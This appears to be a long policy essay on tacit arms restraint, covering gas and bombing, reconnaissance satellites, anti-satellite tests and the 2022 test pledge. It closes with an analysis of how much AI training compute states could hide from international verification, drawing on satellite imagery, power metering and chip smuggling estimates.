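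A service's culture is hard to separate from the technology it uses. German officers disliked gas partly because its equipment clogged supply lines, so their dislike reflected the weapon's practical drawbacks as well as their beliefs about war. Likewise, Britain depended on sea trade and had an obvious interest in condemning submarine attacks on merchant ships. Legro replies that until the late 1930s the British navy expected to fight Japan, another island that depended on shipping, yet it never seriously considered using cheap submarines to blockade it. This is good evidence that habit mattered as well as interest.

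The bombing also has strategic explanations. Germany may have ignored the British raids of May 1940 at first because it was busy conquering France, and later because Hitler hoped for peace with Britain. Some historians think Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German aircraft away from British airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence for this and points out that Churchill had asked in July about being able to bomb Berlin by 1 September. The German air force preferred to support the army, but it still bombed London heavily from that September. Culture may have delayed the escalation more than it determined how far the bombing went.

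Restraint over gas is usually explained by fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, presumes that this fear deterred the Axis. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot explain why states refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and that moral prohibitions mattered too. But governments had also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and had threatened retaliation for bombing, so neither explanation shows by itself why gas turned out differently.

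Price and Desch disagreed more generally about whether cultural theories improve on realism, which attributes state behaviour to power and outside threats. Desch argued that realism was superior. Price answered that realists had to show this in cases hard for realism, the same standard Desch applied to cultural theories.

Legro's comparison gives good reason to doubt that a weapon's properties alone decide whether restraint lasts. It can't show that technical change has no effect, because Britain and Germany had broadly similar weapons throughout. The submarine case of 1917 suggests how technology and organisation can work together. Technology made a new breach possible, and an organisation built to carry it out persuaded the government that the breach was worth a great deal.

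### Satellites and the counting of missiles

In the 1960s reconnaissance satellites made it easier for the superpowers to limit their missile forces. In the late 1950s many Americans had believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States had few ways to check, and after May 1960 it could no longer send U-2 aircraft over Soviet territory. That August its CORONA satellites began returning photographs on film, which improved its ability to detect Soviet missiles. By September 1961 the satellites had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than the supposed "missile gap" implied.

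CORONA satellites searched wide areas until 1972, according to the National Security Archive. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took more detailed pictures. A missile silo takes months to build and stays in place, so analysts could count silos using repeated photographs. This raised q in the formula and lowered the false-alarm rate, f.

The photographs also had a military use because they showed where to aim. The Soviet Union had suffered from this in June 1941, when, as War on the Rocks recounts, German aircraft destroyed much of its air force after photographing its airfields. Moscow objected to the satellites at first, and in 1962 it proposed at the United Nations to outlaw spying from space. CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* records that a UN legal committee failed to agree on any matter of substance. In October 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from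 Space* was still reporting bitter Soviet complaints about espionage.

The Soviet position changed as the country gained its own satellites. War on the Rocks dates mutual acceptance to 1962, when both countries had photographic satellites and knew it, but that may be slightly early. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) describes a July 1963 memorandum in which the director of the CIA told the secretary of state that the United States had "for some time tried to determine" whether Soviet satellites were taking photographs. The CIA had by then obtained reproductions of the pictures. That autumn the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a ban, which would have applied to its own satellites too.

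Each government now had something valuable to lose if it started attacking the other's satellites. Secrecy probably also helped. Washington did not officially admit that it had photographic satellites until 1978, so Moscow could tolerate them without publicly conceding that foreigners were photographing its territory. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2007) show that American officials debated whether to disclose more about the programme to other parts of the government, the public, allies and even the Soviet Union.

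The United States and the Soviet Union had tacitly tolerated each other's satellites, and the SALT I agreements of 1972 made this a treaty obligation. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them, and not to conceal things in order to prevent verification.

Satellites made restraint over launchers easier to verify, but they were better at counting launchers than at showing what the missiles could do. The Space Review finds signs that by the early 1970s people outside the satellite programme were overestimating its abilities, while those who built and operated the satellites worried about their limitations. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. This made restraint over launchers less valuable, because SALT I limited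 launchers but not warheads, and both countries could add many more warheads without breaking the agreement.

Soviet tolerance of American satellites in the early 1960s is also weaker evidence of restraint than it appears. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 as soon as it could, but it had no reliable way to destroy a satellite, so it may have tolerated them only because it could not stop them. Leaving them alone became a real choice in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union began testing weapons that could reach satellites.

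## Anti-satellite tests: restraint from 1985 to the pledges of 2022 and after

The Soviet weapon was a satellite. Controllers launched it into an orbit close to the target's, steered it nearer over one or two orbits, and then blew it up so that fragments would hit the target. The Soviet Union tested this method about twenty times between 1968 and June 1982, with a pause of several years in the early 1970s. The United States relied on ground-launched missiles. In 1963 it fired a Nike-Zeus, a missile built to carry a nuclear warhead, at a spent rocket stage in orbit. It kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles until 1975.

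### The moratorium of 1983 and the American test

In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting US senators that the Soviet Union would not put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries refrained. The Soviet Union already had a working weapon, while the United States was still developing a new one, so a halt would have preserved a Soviet lead. President Reagan's administration would not match the promise and argued that nobody could verify a ban.

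The new American anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon was a small missile that an F-15 fighter released while climbing steeply. On 13 September 1985 it destroyed an American research satellite, Solwind P78-1, at an altitude of 555 kilometres. According to *What kinetic ASAT testing tells us about space security governance*, a report by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, NASA scientists had calculated that the debris would stay in orbit until the 1990s and that a planned space station would need stronger shielding. Moscow had warned that such a test would release it from its promise, but did not resume testing.

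In December 1985 Congress imposed the restraint that Reagan had refused, barring tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them. The Air Force launched two target satellites that month but never fired at them. The next year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988, after its cost had risen steeply.

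No country destroyed another satellite with a missile until January 2007, more than 21 years after the Solwind test. But in September 1986 the American missile defence programme deliberately crashed two spacecraft into each other in low orbit. It called the collision a missile defence experiment, and Congress's ban did not prevent it.

### Restraint or lack of need?

The United States and the Soviet Union showed real restraint between 1983 and 1988. Both could destroy satellites, American law made the halt in American testing depend on Soviet behaviour, and Reagan's veto threat shows that his administration wanted to keep testing. Each side had also publicly stated its condition, so the restraint rested on an informal understanding, though the two governments had never negotiated it.

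The evidence for restraint is much thinner after 1988. The Pentagon developed another ground-launched weapon in the 1990s but never tested it against an object in space. Project Ploughshares describes the whole period up to 2007 as a moratorium observed by both Washington and Moscow, but neither had much reason to test. The Russian armed forces were short of money for much of that time, and the United States no longer had a rival whose satellites worried it.

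Government records could show whether officials shelved tests because the other country was holding back or because of budget cuts and technical delays. If American restraint had depended on that of rivals, the United States should have seen China's 2007 test as freeing it to test again. An American ship did destroy a satellite thirteen months later, but Washington gave a different reason. For now, it is safer to conclude that reciprocity mattered in the 1980s and that lack of interest explains most of the later lull in testing.

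### Four satellites in fifteen years

Between 2007 and 2021, four countries each destroyed one of their own satellites.

| Date | Country | Target | Altitude | Debris | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | 865 km | 3,449 tracked pieces | A test aimed at no country |
| 20 February 2008 | United States | USA-193, a failed reconnaissance satellite | About 250 km | About 200 tracked pieces | Toxic fuel might have reached the ground |
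| 27 March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, a military satellite | About 300 km | Hundreds of fragments | Protecting Indian satellites, at a height chosen to limit debris |
| 15 November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408, a Soviet electronic intelligence satellite | 480 km | At least 1,500 tracked pieces | Strengthening defence, with no danger from debris |

Debris generally lasts longer at higher altitudes, where there is less air to slow the fragments until they fall and burn up. Most of the American debris came down within a year, but the Chinese fragments were so high that many will stay in orbit for decades. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* from the Secure World Foundation, an American group that works on the safe use of space, counts 6,904 tracked pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, about half of them from the single Chinese test. Of the 6,904 pieces,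 2,773 were still in orbit.

Tracked pieces are at least ten centimetres across, but at orbital speed even a fleck of paint can damage a satellite. Debris also endangers the country that made it. Russian cosmonauts had to shelter with the rest of the crew when the International Space Station passed through the cloud from Cosmos 1408.

None of the four could have expected to go unnoticed. Six days after the Chinese test, before any government had confirmed it, the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis wrote about a possible satellite break-up in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *War in space?*. Motives were harder to establish. In August 2008, Lewis bluntly dismissed the American explanation about toxic fuel. Whether or not that explanation was true, the United States had shown that it could hit a satellite, and had done so without calling the strike a weapons test.

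### Interceptors that can hit satellites

The American ship used a modified SM-3, a missile designed to shoot down other missiles. India also used a missile defence interceptor, and China probably did too. Some experts think the Russian weapon was Nudol, which is based on similar technology and had flown at least ten times without hitting anything.

A missile defence interceptor and an anti-satellite missile need much the same rocket motor, guidance and sensors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that such a missile can reach an altitude of about half its maximum range. This is because, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, an object launched at speed v travels at most v²/g along the ground and at most v²/2g straight up, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.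 An interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could therefore reach satellites at about 1,000 kilometres, higher than any of the four targets.

Satellites are easier to hit than missiles. They follow predictable paths, so an attacker can choose when to strike, whereas missile defence crews must be ready for a launch at any time and may have to pick out a warhead among decoys. A country that builds missile defences therefore acquires much of the ability to attack satellites, whether or not it wants to. Since the Cold War, the United States has never said that it intends to deploy a dedicated anti-satellite missile.

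This overlap makes restraint hard to interpret. A country can fire an interceptor at an empty point in space, or at a ballistic missile, and learn much of what it would learn by destroying a satellite. When China announced a missile defence test in July 2014, the US government said it was a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon, and both descriptions could have been true. Vaynman and Volpe found that military and civilian space technology had become hard to tell apart, and the same problem arises here between two military technologies, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons.

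### Why certain detection was not enough

When detection is certain (q = 1), the earlier condition for restraint depends only on temptation, patience and punishment. With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, restraint should hold until T passes 21. But if other countries barely react to a test, so that each year after a breach is worth 2.9 instead of 1, a state that breaks restraint loses only 0.9 in discounted future value. It would then test for any immediate gain larger than 0.9, even though everyone would see it. The collapse therefore points to a large temptation, a weak punishment, or a state that had never been part of the bargain.

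China and India had not taken part in the restraint of the 1980s. Neither could destroy a satellite then, so neither had given anything up, and no rival had held back in return. A country also gains more from its first successful test than from later ones. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi 2023), a study based on government statements and interviews, cites a Chinese interviewee who says India tested to show that it belonged to the club of space powers, and who argues that a country with a proven weapon has no technical reason to demonstrate it again. Consistent with this, none of the four countries has repeated its test with the same weapon.

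A threat to respond after a state's first successful anti-satellite test is weak because the response cannot take away what the state has learned. A successful test resembles breakout in this respect, although it does not defeat anyone. To deter a newcomer, rivals would have to make the consequences clear before the test.

Other governments did little even after the tests. Project Ploughshares thinks they could have responded more strongly to China in 2007. After India's test, the US State Department noted India's effort to limit debris and did not condemn the test. By then many governments seemed to object more to long-lived debris than to the destruction of satellites. The US armed forces adopted a similar standard in 2021, committing to avoid "long-lived debris". Russia could then claim that the debris from its own test was insignificant. The rule had changed from no destructive tests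 to not too much debris, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests is harder to keep. Russia drew much sharper criticism than China or India had, including from NASA, the British military and several allied governments, but it faced little beyond criticism.

Changes in how armies fight also made anti-satellite weapons more tempting. In 1985 satellites mainly gave warning, carried messages and photographed the enemy's territory. By 2007 American forces used them to navigate, guide bombs and direct operations far from home. The United States therefore had more to lose if satellites were attacked, so a rival that depended on them less had more to gain from being able to destroy them. Russia saw the same effect in Ukraine, whose army used commercial satellites. A Russian interviewee told Sooi that there were "enough tasty targets in space" to make anti-satellite missiles useful.

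Dependence explains why China and Russia wanted anti-satellite weapons, but it is a weaker explanation of why they destroyed satellites to test them. They could have continued with tests that left no debris, as Russia had done for years. Destroying a satellite gives further proof that the weapon works and demonstrates it to other states. The wish to demonstrate a new capability and the expectation of mild punishment together best explain the tests of 2007 and 2019.

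Russia is a partial exception because it inherited the Soviet moratorium. It was testing a new kind of weapon, but it was also massing troops near Ukraine, so worsening political relations may have lowered the value it placed on restraint. Interpreting the American case depends on whether Washington told the truth about the fuel. If it did not, the United States may have been responding to China.

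Restraint seems to have eroded rather than openly collapsed. Eleven years passed between the second and third of these tests, and none of the later three governments officially cited an earlier test as its reason.

### The pledge of April 2022

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent weapon travels from the Earth to its target without first entering orbit. The State Department described the commitment as "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (quoted in Kimball 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*).

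The pledge is worded narrowly. The United States may still build and keep anti-satellite missiles, test them without destroying anything, and use them in war. It may also test weapons that attack from orbit.

The pledges are narrow partly because a narrow commitment is easier to verify. Governments and companies can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, so a breach is easy to detect. A general ban on space weapons would be much harder to define because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. American diplomats had for years resisted proposals based on classifying objects as weapons. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how they began instead to argue about which behaviour was responsible.

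The wording also protected missile defence. Kimball notes that the United States had long been wary of binding limits because they might restrict its ground-based interceptors or future space-based ones. The United States gave up little by making the pledge. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, point out that it largely put into words what the country had done since 2008, and that other weapons against satellites would probably be more useful to it. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, the Defense Department strongly supported the pledge because debris obstructs its own use of space.

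Some Americans objected to the decision. Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said in a statement quoted by Inside Defense that it "mistakes activity for achievement" and did nothing to deter America's adversaries. The United States had also given up the bargaining power that Congress kept in 1985, because it did not make its restraint conditional on what Russia and China did.

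Canada joined the pledge in May 2022. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia had followed by the end of the year, as Project Ploughshares' *Ready for lift-off?* (2022) records. Costa Rica and Norway brought the total to 37 states in October 2023. The United States is the only member that has ever destroyed a satellite, so the others promised not to do something they had never done, although a few of them, such as Japan, have much of the necessary technology.

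On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. The resolution described restraint as "an urgent, initial measure" to prevent damage in space (quoted in The Diplomat's *Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important*, 2022). China and Russia voted against it, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India and Pakistan abstained. Far more governments voted for the resolution than made the pledge. Sooi found that this was partly because many developing countries lack the expertise to judge what the pledge would commit them to.

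### Objections from Moscow and Beijing

Russia and China argued that the United States had finished its own tests before asking others to stop. In Russia's words, "certain states won't have a shield while others still have a sword". Russia and China have also tested, so they can't fairly make this complaint, though a country that has never tested could. Washington could have made much the same complaint about Andropov's moratorium in 1983, when the Soviet Union was ahead.

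Russia and China have a stronger complaint about the pledge's scope. It restrains the missile tests that they have carried out but not the technologies in which the United States is strong. They instead want a binding treaty against placing weapons in orbit. Yet the 2014 version of their draft would not have banned building missiles that attack satellites from the ground, or testing them on a country's own satellites, so China's test in 2007 and Russia's in 2021 would both have been legal under it. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values.

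Sooi's Chinese interviewee also said that China wants to keep the option of destroying one of its own satellites as a warning if it comes under severe threat, even if it has no plan to test. The interviewee suspected that the United States could destroy a satellite as it did in 2008 and again call it a safety measure. The pledge would not clearly forbid that, since it covers only "testing". These remarks came from one person in a short research project, but they match the official Chinese position that the resolution would serve American military superiority. Russian and Chinese interviewees both said that hostility between the great powers made it hard to support an American proposal.

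### Weapons that leave no debris

The Chinese interviewee predicted that if governments banned these missiles, states would look for other ways to achieve the same ends. Other methods were already in use, and the Secure World Foundation (2026) reports that only methods that do not destroy satellites have featured in recent wars.

A satellite that manoeuvres close to another may be inspecting it, listening to its signals, practising a repair or preparing an attack. American officials said in March 2025 that China was "practicing dogfighting" in low orbit, and a Russian satellite named Luch spent years moving from one communications satellite to another. Telescopes and radar can follow these approaches but cannot show what the operators intend. More countries now want "bodyguard" satellites to protect valuable ones, and these bodyguards also need to be able to manoeuvre close to other satellites.

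Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal with radio noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both can stop when the operator switches off the transmitter. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that jamming of navigation and communications satellites is increasing, though legal scholars agree that international law prohibits it in peacetime. Russia and Iran have jammed on a large scale, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). The victim usually notices and can often locate a powerful transmitter, which means many governments know who is responsible for the jamming and still tolerate it.

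Cyberattacks are harder to see and to attribute. An intruder can disrupt a satellite service by disabling its ground stations or modems, without touching the satellite. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems that used the commercial KA-SAT satellite. Western governments did not formally blame Russia until May.

There is little evidence that the pledge caused this pattern, though it resembles displacement. Russia's Luch satellite had been approaching other satellites since 2014, and Russia was jamming navigation signals well before 2022. Destructive tests were too rare for a fall in their number to be strong evidence of a change in behaviour. States probably prefer these methods mainly because they are reversible and often deniable, and do not scatter fragments through orbits the states themselves use.

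### The position at the end of 2026

The United States still appears to be keeping its pledge. It has not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the Trump administration does not seem to have publicly withdrawn or reaffirmed the commitment. No other country is known to have destroyed one with a missile since November 2021. But the pledge is not American law, and any president can drop it. Two resolutions in Congress that supported the UN vote lapsed. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the Lowy Institute found that none mentioned the pledge.

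Restraint over other weapons has weakened much more clearly. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) calls this the first American admission that it had deployed weapons in space. Meink did not say whether the weapons could physically strike a satellite or only interfere with it. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the announcement ignored the possible consequences of a conflict (The Straits Times, *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences*, 2026). In October the Chinese disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the UN that voluntary rules had failed to stop the arming of space, according to Xinhua.

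Later that month China tried to hit a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from a satellite. AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) describes it as China's first test of a weapon fired from a satellite. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said China had tried to mask the test with a simultaneous launch from the ground. It is unclear whether the projectile hit anything. The public did not learn the details until December, whereas it had learned of the 2007 test within days. The American pledge would not have covered the test even if China had joined, because the weapon was fired from orbit and the target was not a satellite.

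Meink has since said that the United States and its allies limited their work on space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but that Chinese tests over decades made this restraint irresponsible (Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*). This is a rare official description of tacit restraint and its collapse, though Meink is seeking money for the weapons. Meink had announced the American deployment six weeks before the October test, so that test cannot have prompted it, but the older Chinese tests may have.

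Interceptors in orbit would make the pledge's scope even less clear. President Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence plan includes them, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in December that the programme was on track. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile could probably also hit a satellite passing nearby. The United States could test one against a missile, or even destroy a satellite with it, without breaking its pledge, which covers only missiles launched from Earth. Russia and China would then have good reason to think the pledge restricts their weapons but not American ones.

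Since early 2024, American officials have also accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. An explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once; radiation from an American high-altitude nuclear test damaged several in 1962. Such a weapon would be more useful than a missile against the large networks of small satellites that companies now operate, which can lose one or two satellites with little effect. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty also gives nobody a right to inspect a satellite before launch, so other countries would see the satellite go up but might not be able to tell that it carried a warhead.

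## Hidden compute: how large an AI project could escape notice?

A large AI data centre, like a satellite, is easy to spot, but its exterior doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. A state that wants to know whether a rival is holding back has to find the chips and work out what they are doing.

### The traces of a training run

Developers train an AI model by doing an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised chips. For a large model, they have to buy the chips, put them in a building, supply electricity, remove the heat and hire people to keep everything running. All this leaves evidence. Sellers and customs offices record shipments, builders apply for permits, utilities meter power, cooling equipment shows up in aerial photographs, and engineers change jobs or talk.

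Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing power. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer might get 40 per cent of that. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run amounts to:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. Even efficient cooling would raise the total to roughly 140. Epoch AI (2025), a research group, gives a typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt for an AI data centre, so this one would cost about $4 billion. By Epoch's figures for national grids, it would use about 0.01 per cent of China's average electricity supply. National statistics would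 not reveal it, but the local utility would almost certainly notice it.

A developer with 5,000 chips would draw only 7 megawatts but would need almost five years to do the same work. That would rarely make sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Suppose a project must finish by a certain date and the useful computing it can buy grows at a continuous rate g. A run lasting T years must start T years before the deadline, so its output is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g.

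*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies this rule to recent growth in chip performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending, and finds that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months. Under a strict international agreement that slowed all three kinds of growth, it would be about two years. A secret project can therefore only partly make up for having few chips by taking longer.

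### Newer chips and better methods

The H100 dates from 2022, and analysts compare later chips with it by converting them into "H100-equivalents". According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips equal about 18 H100s, so about 44,000 B200s could replace the 100,000 H100s in the example. On Parshall's figures, this would cut the power needed from 140 megawatts to a little under 90.

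The example also assumes that the developer trains with 16-bit numbers. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train at that lower precision needs half as many chips or half as much time.

Better training methods make a bigger difference. Parshall uses a rate of threefold per year for recent gains in training efficiency. If that rate holds, a developer can produce an equally capable model a year later with a third of the operations. Scher and Thiergart report that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. The table applies these rates to a 90-day run, starting from the original H100 example.

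| Years later | Operations needed | H100-equivalents | Power, same chips | Power, improving chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 140 MW |
| 1 | 1 × 10^26 | 33,000 | 47 MW | 29 MW |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 16 MW | 6 MW |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,700 | 5 MW | 1.3 MW |

These rates are averages from a period of rapid growth and may not continue. Parshall assumes that a strict agreement restricting research would slow the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to 50 per cent. The same project on unchanged chips would then still need about 41 megawatts after three years.

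The projects needed to reach a fixed level of capability are shrinking, so monitoring becomes harder each year if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model above some dangerous level. The most ambitious open projects, however, are growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A state that mainly fears falling behind should therefore worry less about a hidden project the size of last year's leading ones.

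### What satellites, meters, records and spies can find

Cooling equipment makes large data centers discoverable, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch looks for this equipment in satellite and aerial images and compares what it finds with documents. It also uses land-use maps and gas turbine permits, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The largest site on Epoch's list by power, at New Carlisle in Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips.

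The same methods let outsiders estimate the size of data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a November 2026 study of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that uses Chinese-made chips. Epoch estimated its capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, or nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The site is on roughly the same scale as the example, although it was not secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use. With newer chips, 10 megawatts can supply the computing power of more than 11,000 H100s.

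The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test deliberately hidden sites. They think nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They give no probability of finding one, because that depends on what intelligence agencies can do.

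Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American households. Few businesses have such a steady load. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to an estimated 4,000 sites. The utility cut the thefts by over 80 per cent after it began comparing the power entering each part of the network with what customers' meters recorded.

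But Parshall assumes that the investigator can trust the meter readings. This holds when a government polices companies on its own territory, but not when it hides its own project, because it controls the utility. A foreign rival would have to steal the data or obtain it under an agreement. Meters can therefore help a government enforce a promise at home, but that does not show its rival that it has done so.

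Trade records sometimes reveal chips that satellites miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch judges that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a gap shows that goods moved, but not who is using them or for what.

Human sources can reveal what technical monitoring misses. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors as ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. But defectors can take years to come forward, as with the Soviet germ-weapons programme, and an AI project could finish before anyone did. Smaller projects also employ fewer people, so spies have fewer chances to learn about them.

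### Smuggled and untraced chips

Counting untraced chips gives another estimate of how much compute could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a company. They expect further work to trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of all the chips, but it had looked only for large sites, so most of the others are simply in places nobody has catalogued.

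Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing power and more than six times what the example run needs.

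Epoch combined two methods to reach this number. The first starts from public allegations that chips left legitimate supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The first method gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Several of the same cases appear in the evidence for both, so each estimate gives the other less support than an independent one would.

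Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the rest went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

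The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that investigators discover. Epoch uses a central value of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same number of confirmed cases, a discovery rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

Earlier estimates overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS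 estimate and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Individual documents are good evidence of particular routes but a poor guide to the total size of this trade, because they cover very little of it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, well under one per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures.

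Many dealers sold smuggled chips by the dozen or the hundred, and the buyers included universities and ordinary companies, so the chips are not necessarily part of a secret state project. The estimates show how many chips American officials might fail to locate, but not how many the Chinese government could gather in one place unnoticed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power by diverting chips in the year before a strict US–China agreement took effect, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. For the stock of chips at the end of 2025, that would mean roughly 20,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate appears in a passage that a reader quotes beneath the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*.

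That estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's monitoring plan competently and that China is equally competent at diverting chips. The group says that its members disagreed about the problem and that it remains very uncertain. The estimate also depends on the standard of "unambiguous" evidence. Washington might strongly suspect a much smaller diversion, as it does nuclear testing at Lop Nur, and still be unable to prove it.

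### Known buildings, unknown work

A state could carry out a secret training run at a known site. Colossus 2 has about eleven times the computing power in the example, so it could perform the same 3 × 10^26 operations in about eight days. A tenth of its computing power would be enough to finish in under three months. Satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling equipment whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model.

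Hidden compute therefore includes chips at sites a rival does not know about, and chips at known sites if the rival cannot tell what they are used for. Finding an undeclared building may be enough to raise an alarm, especially if the two states have agreed to declare such buildings. At a known site, the rival needs information from inside to learn how the chips are used. Without it, the detection probability q in the earlier formula may be close to zero even for work at the world's most visible data centres.

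Electricity use could help a little with detection. Parshall cites research by Kimpson and colleagues showing that training draws power in a different pattern from inference, the work of answering users. An observer with access to the site's meter could tell the two apart, but the meter would not show which model the developer was training or whether the run broke an agreement.

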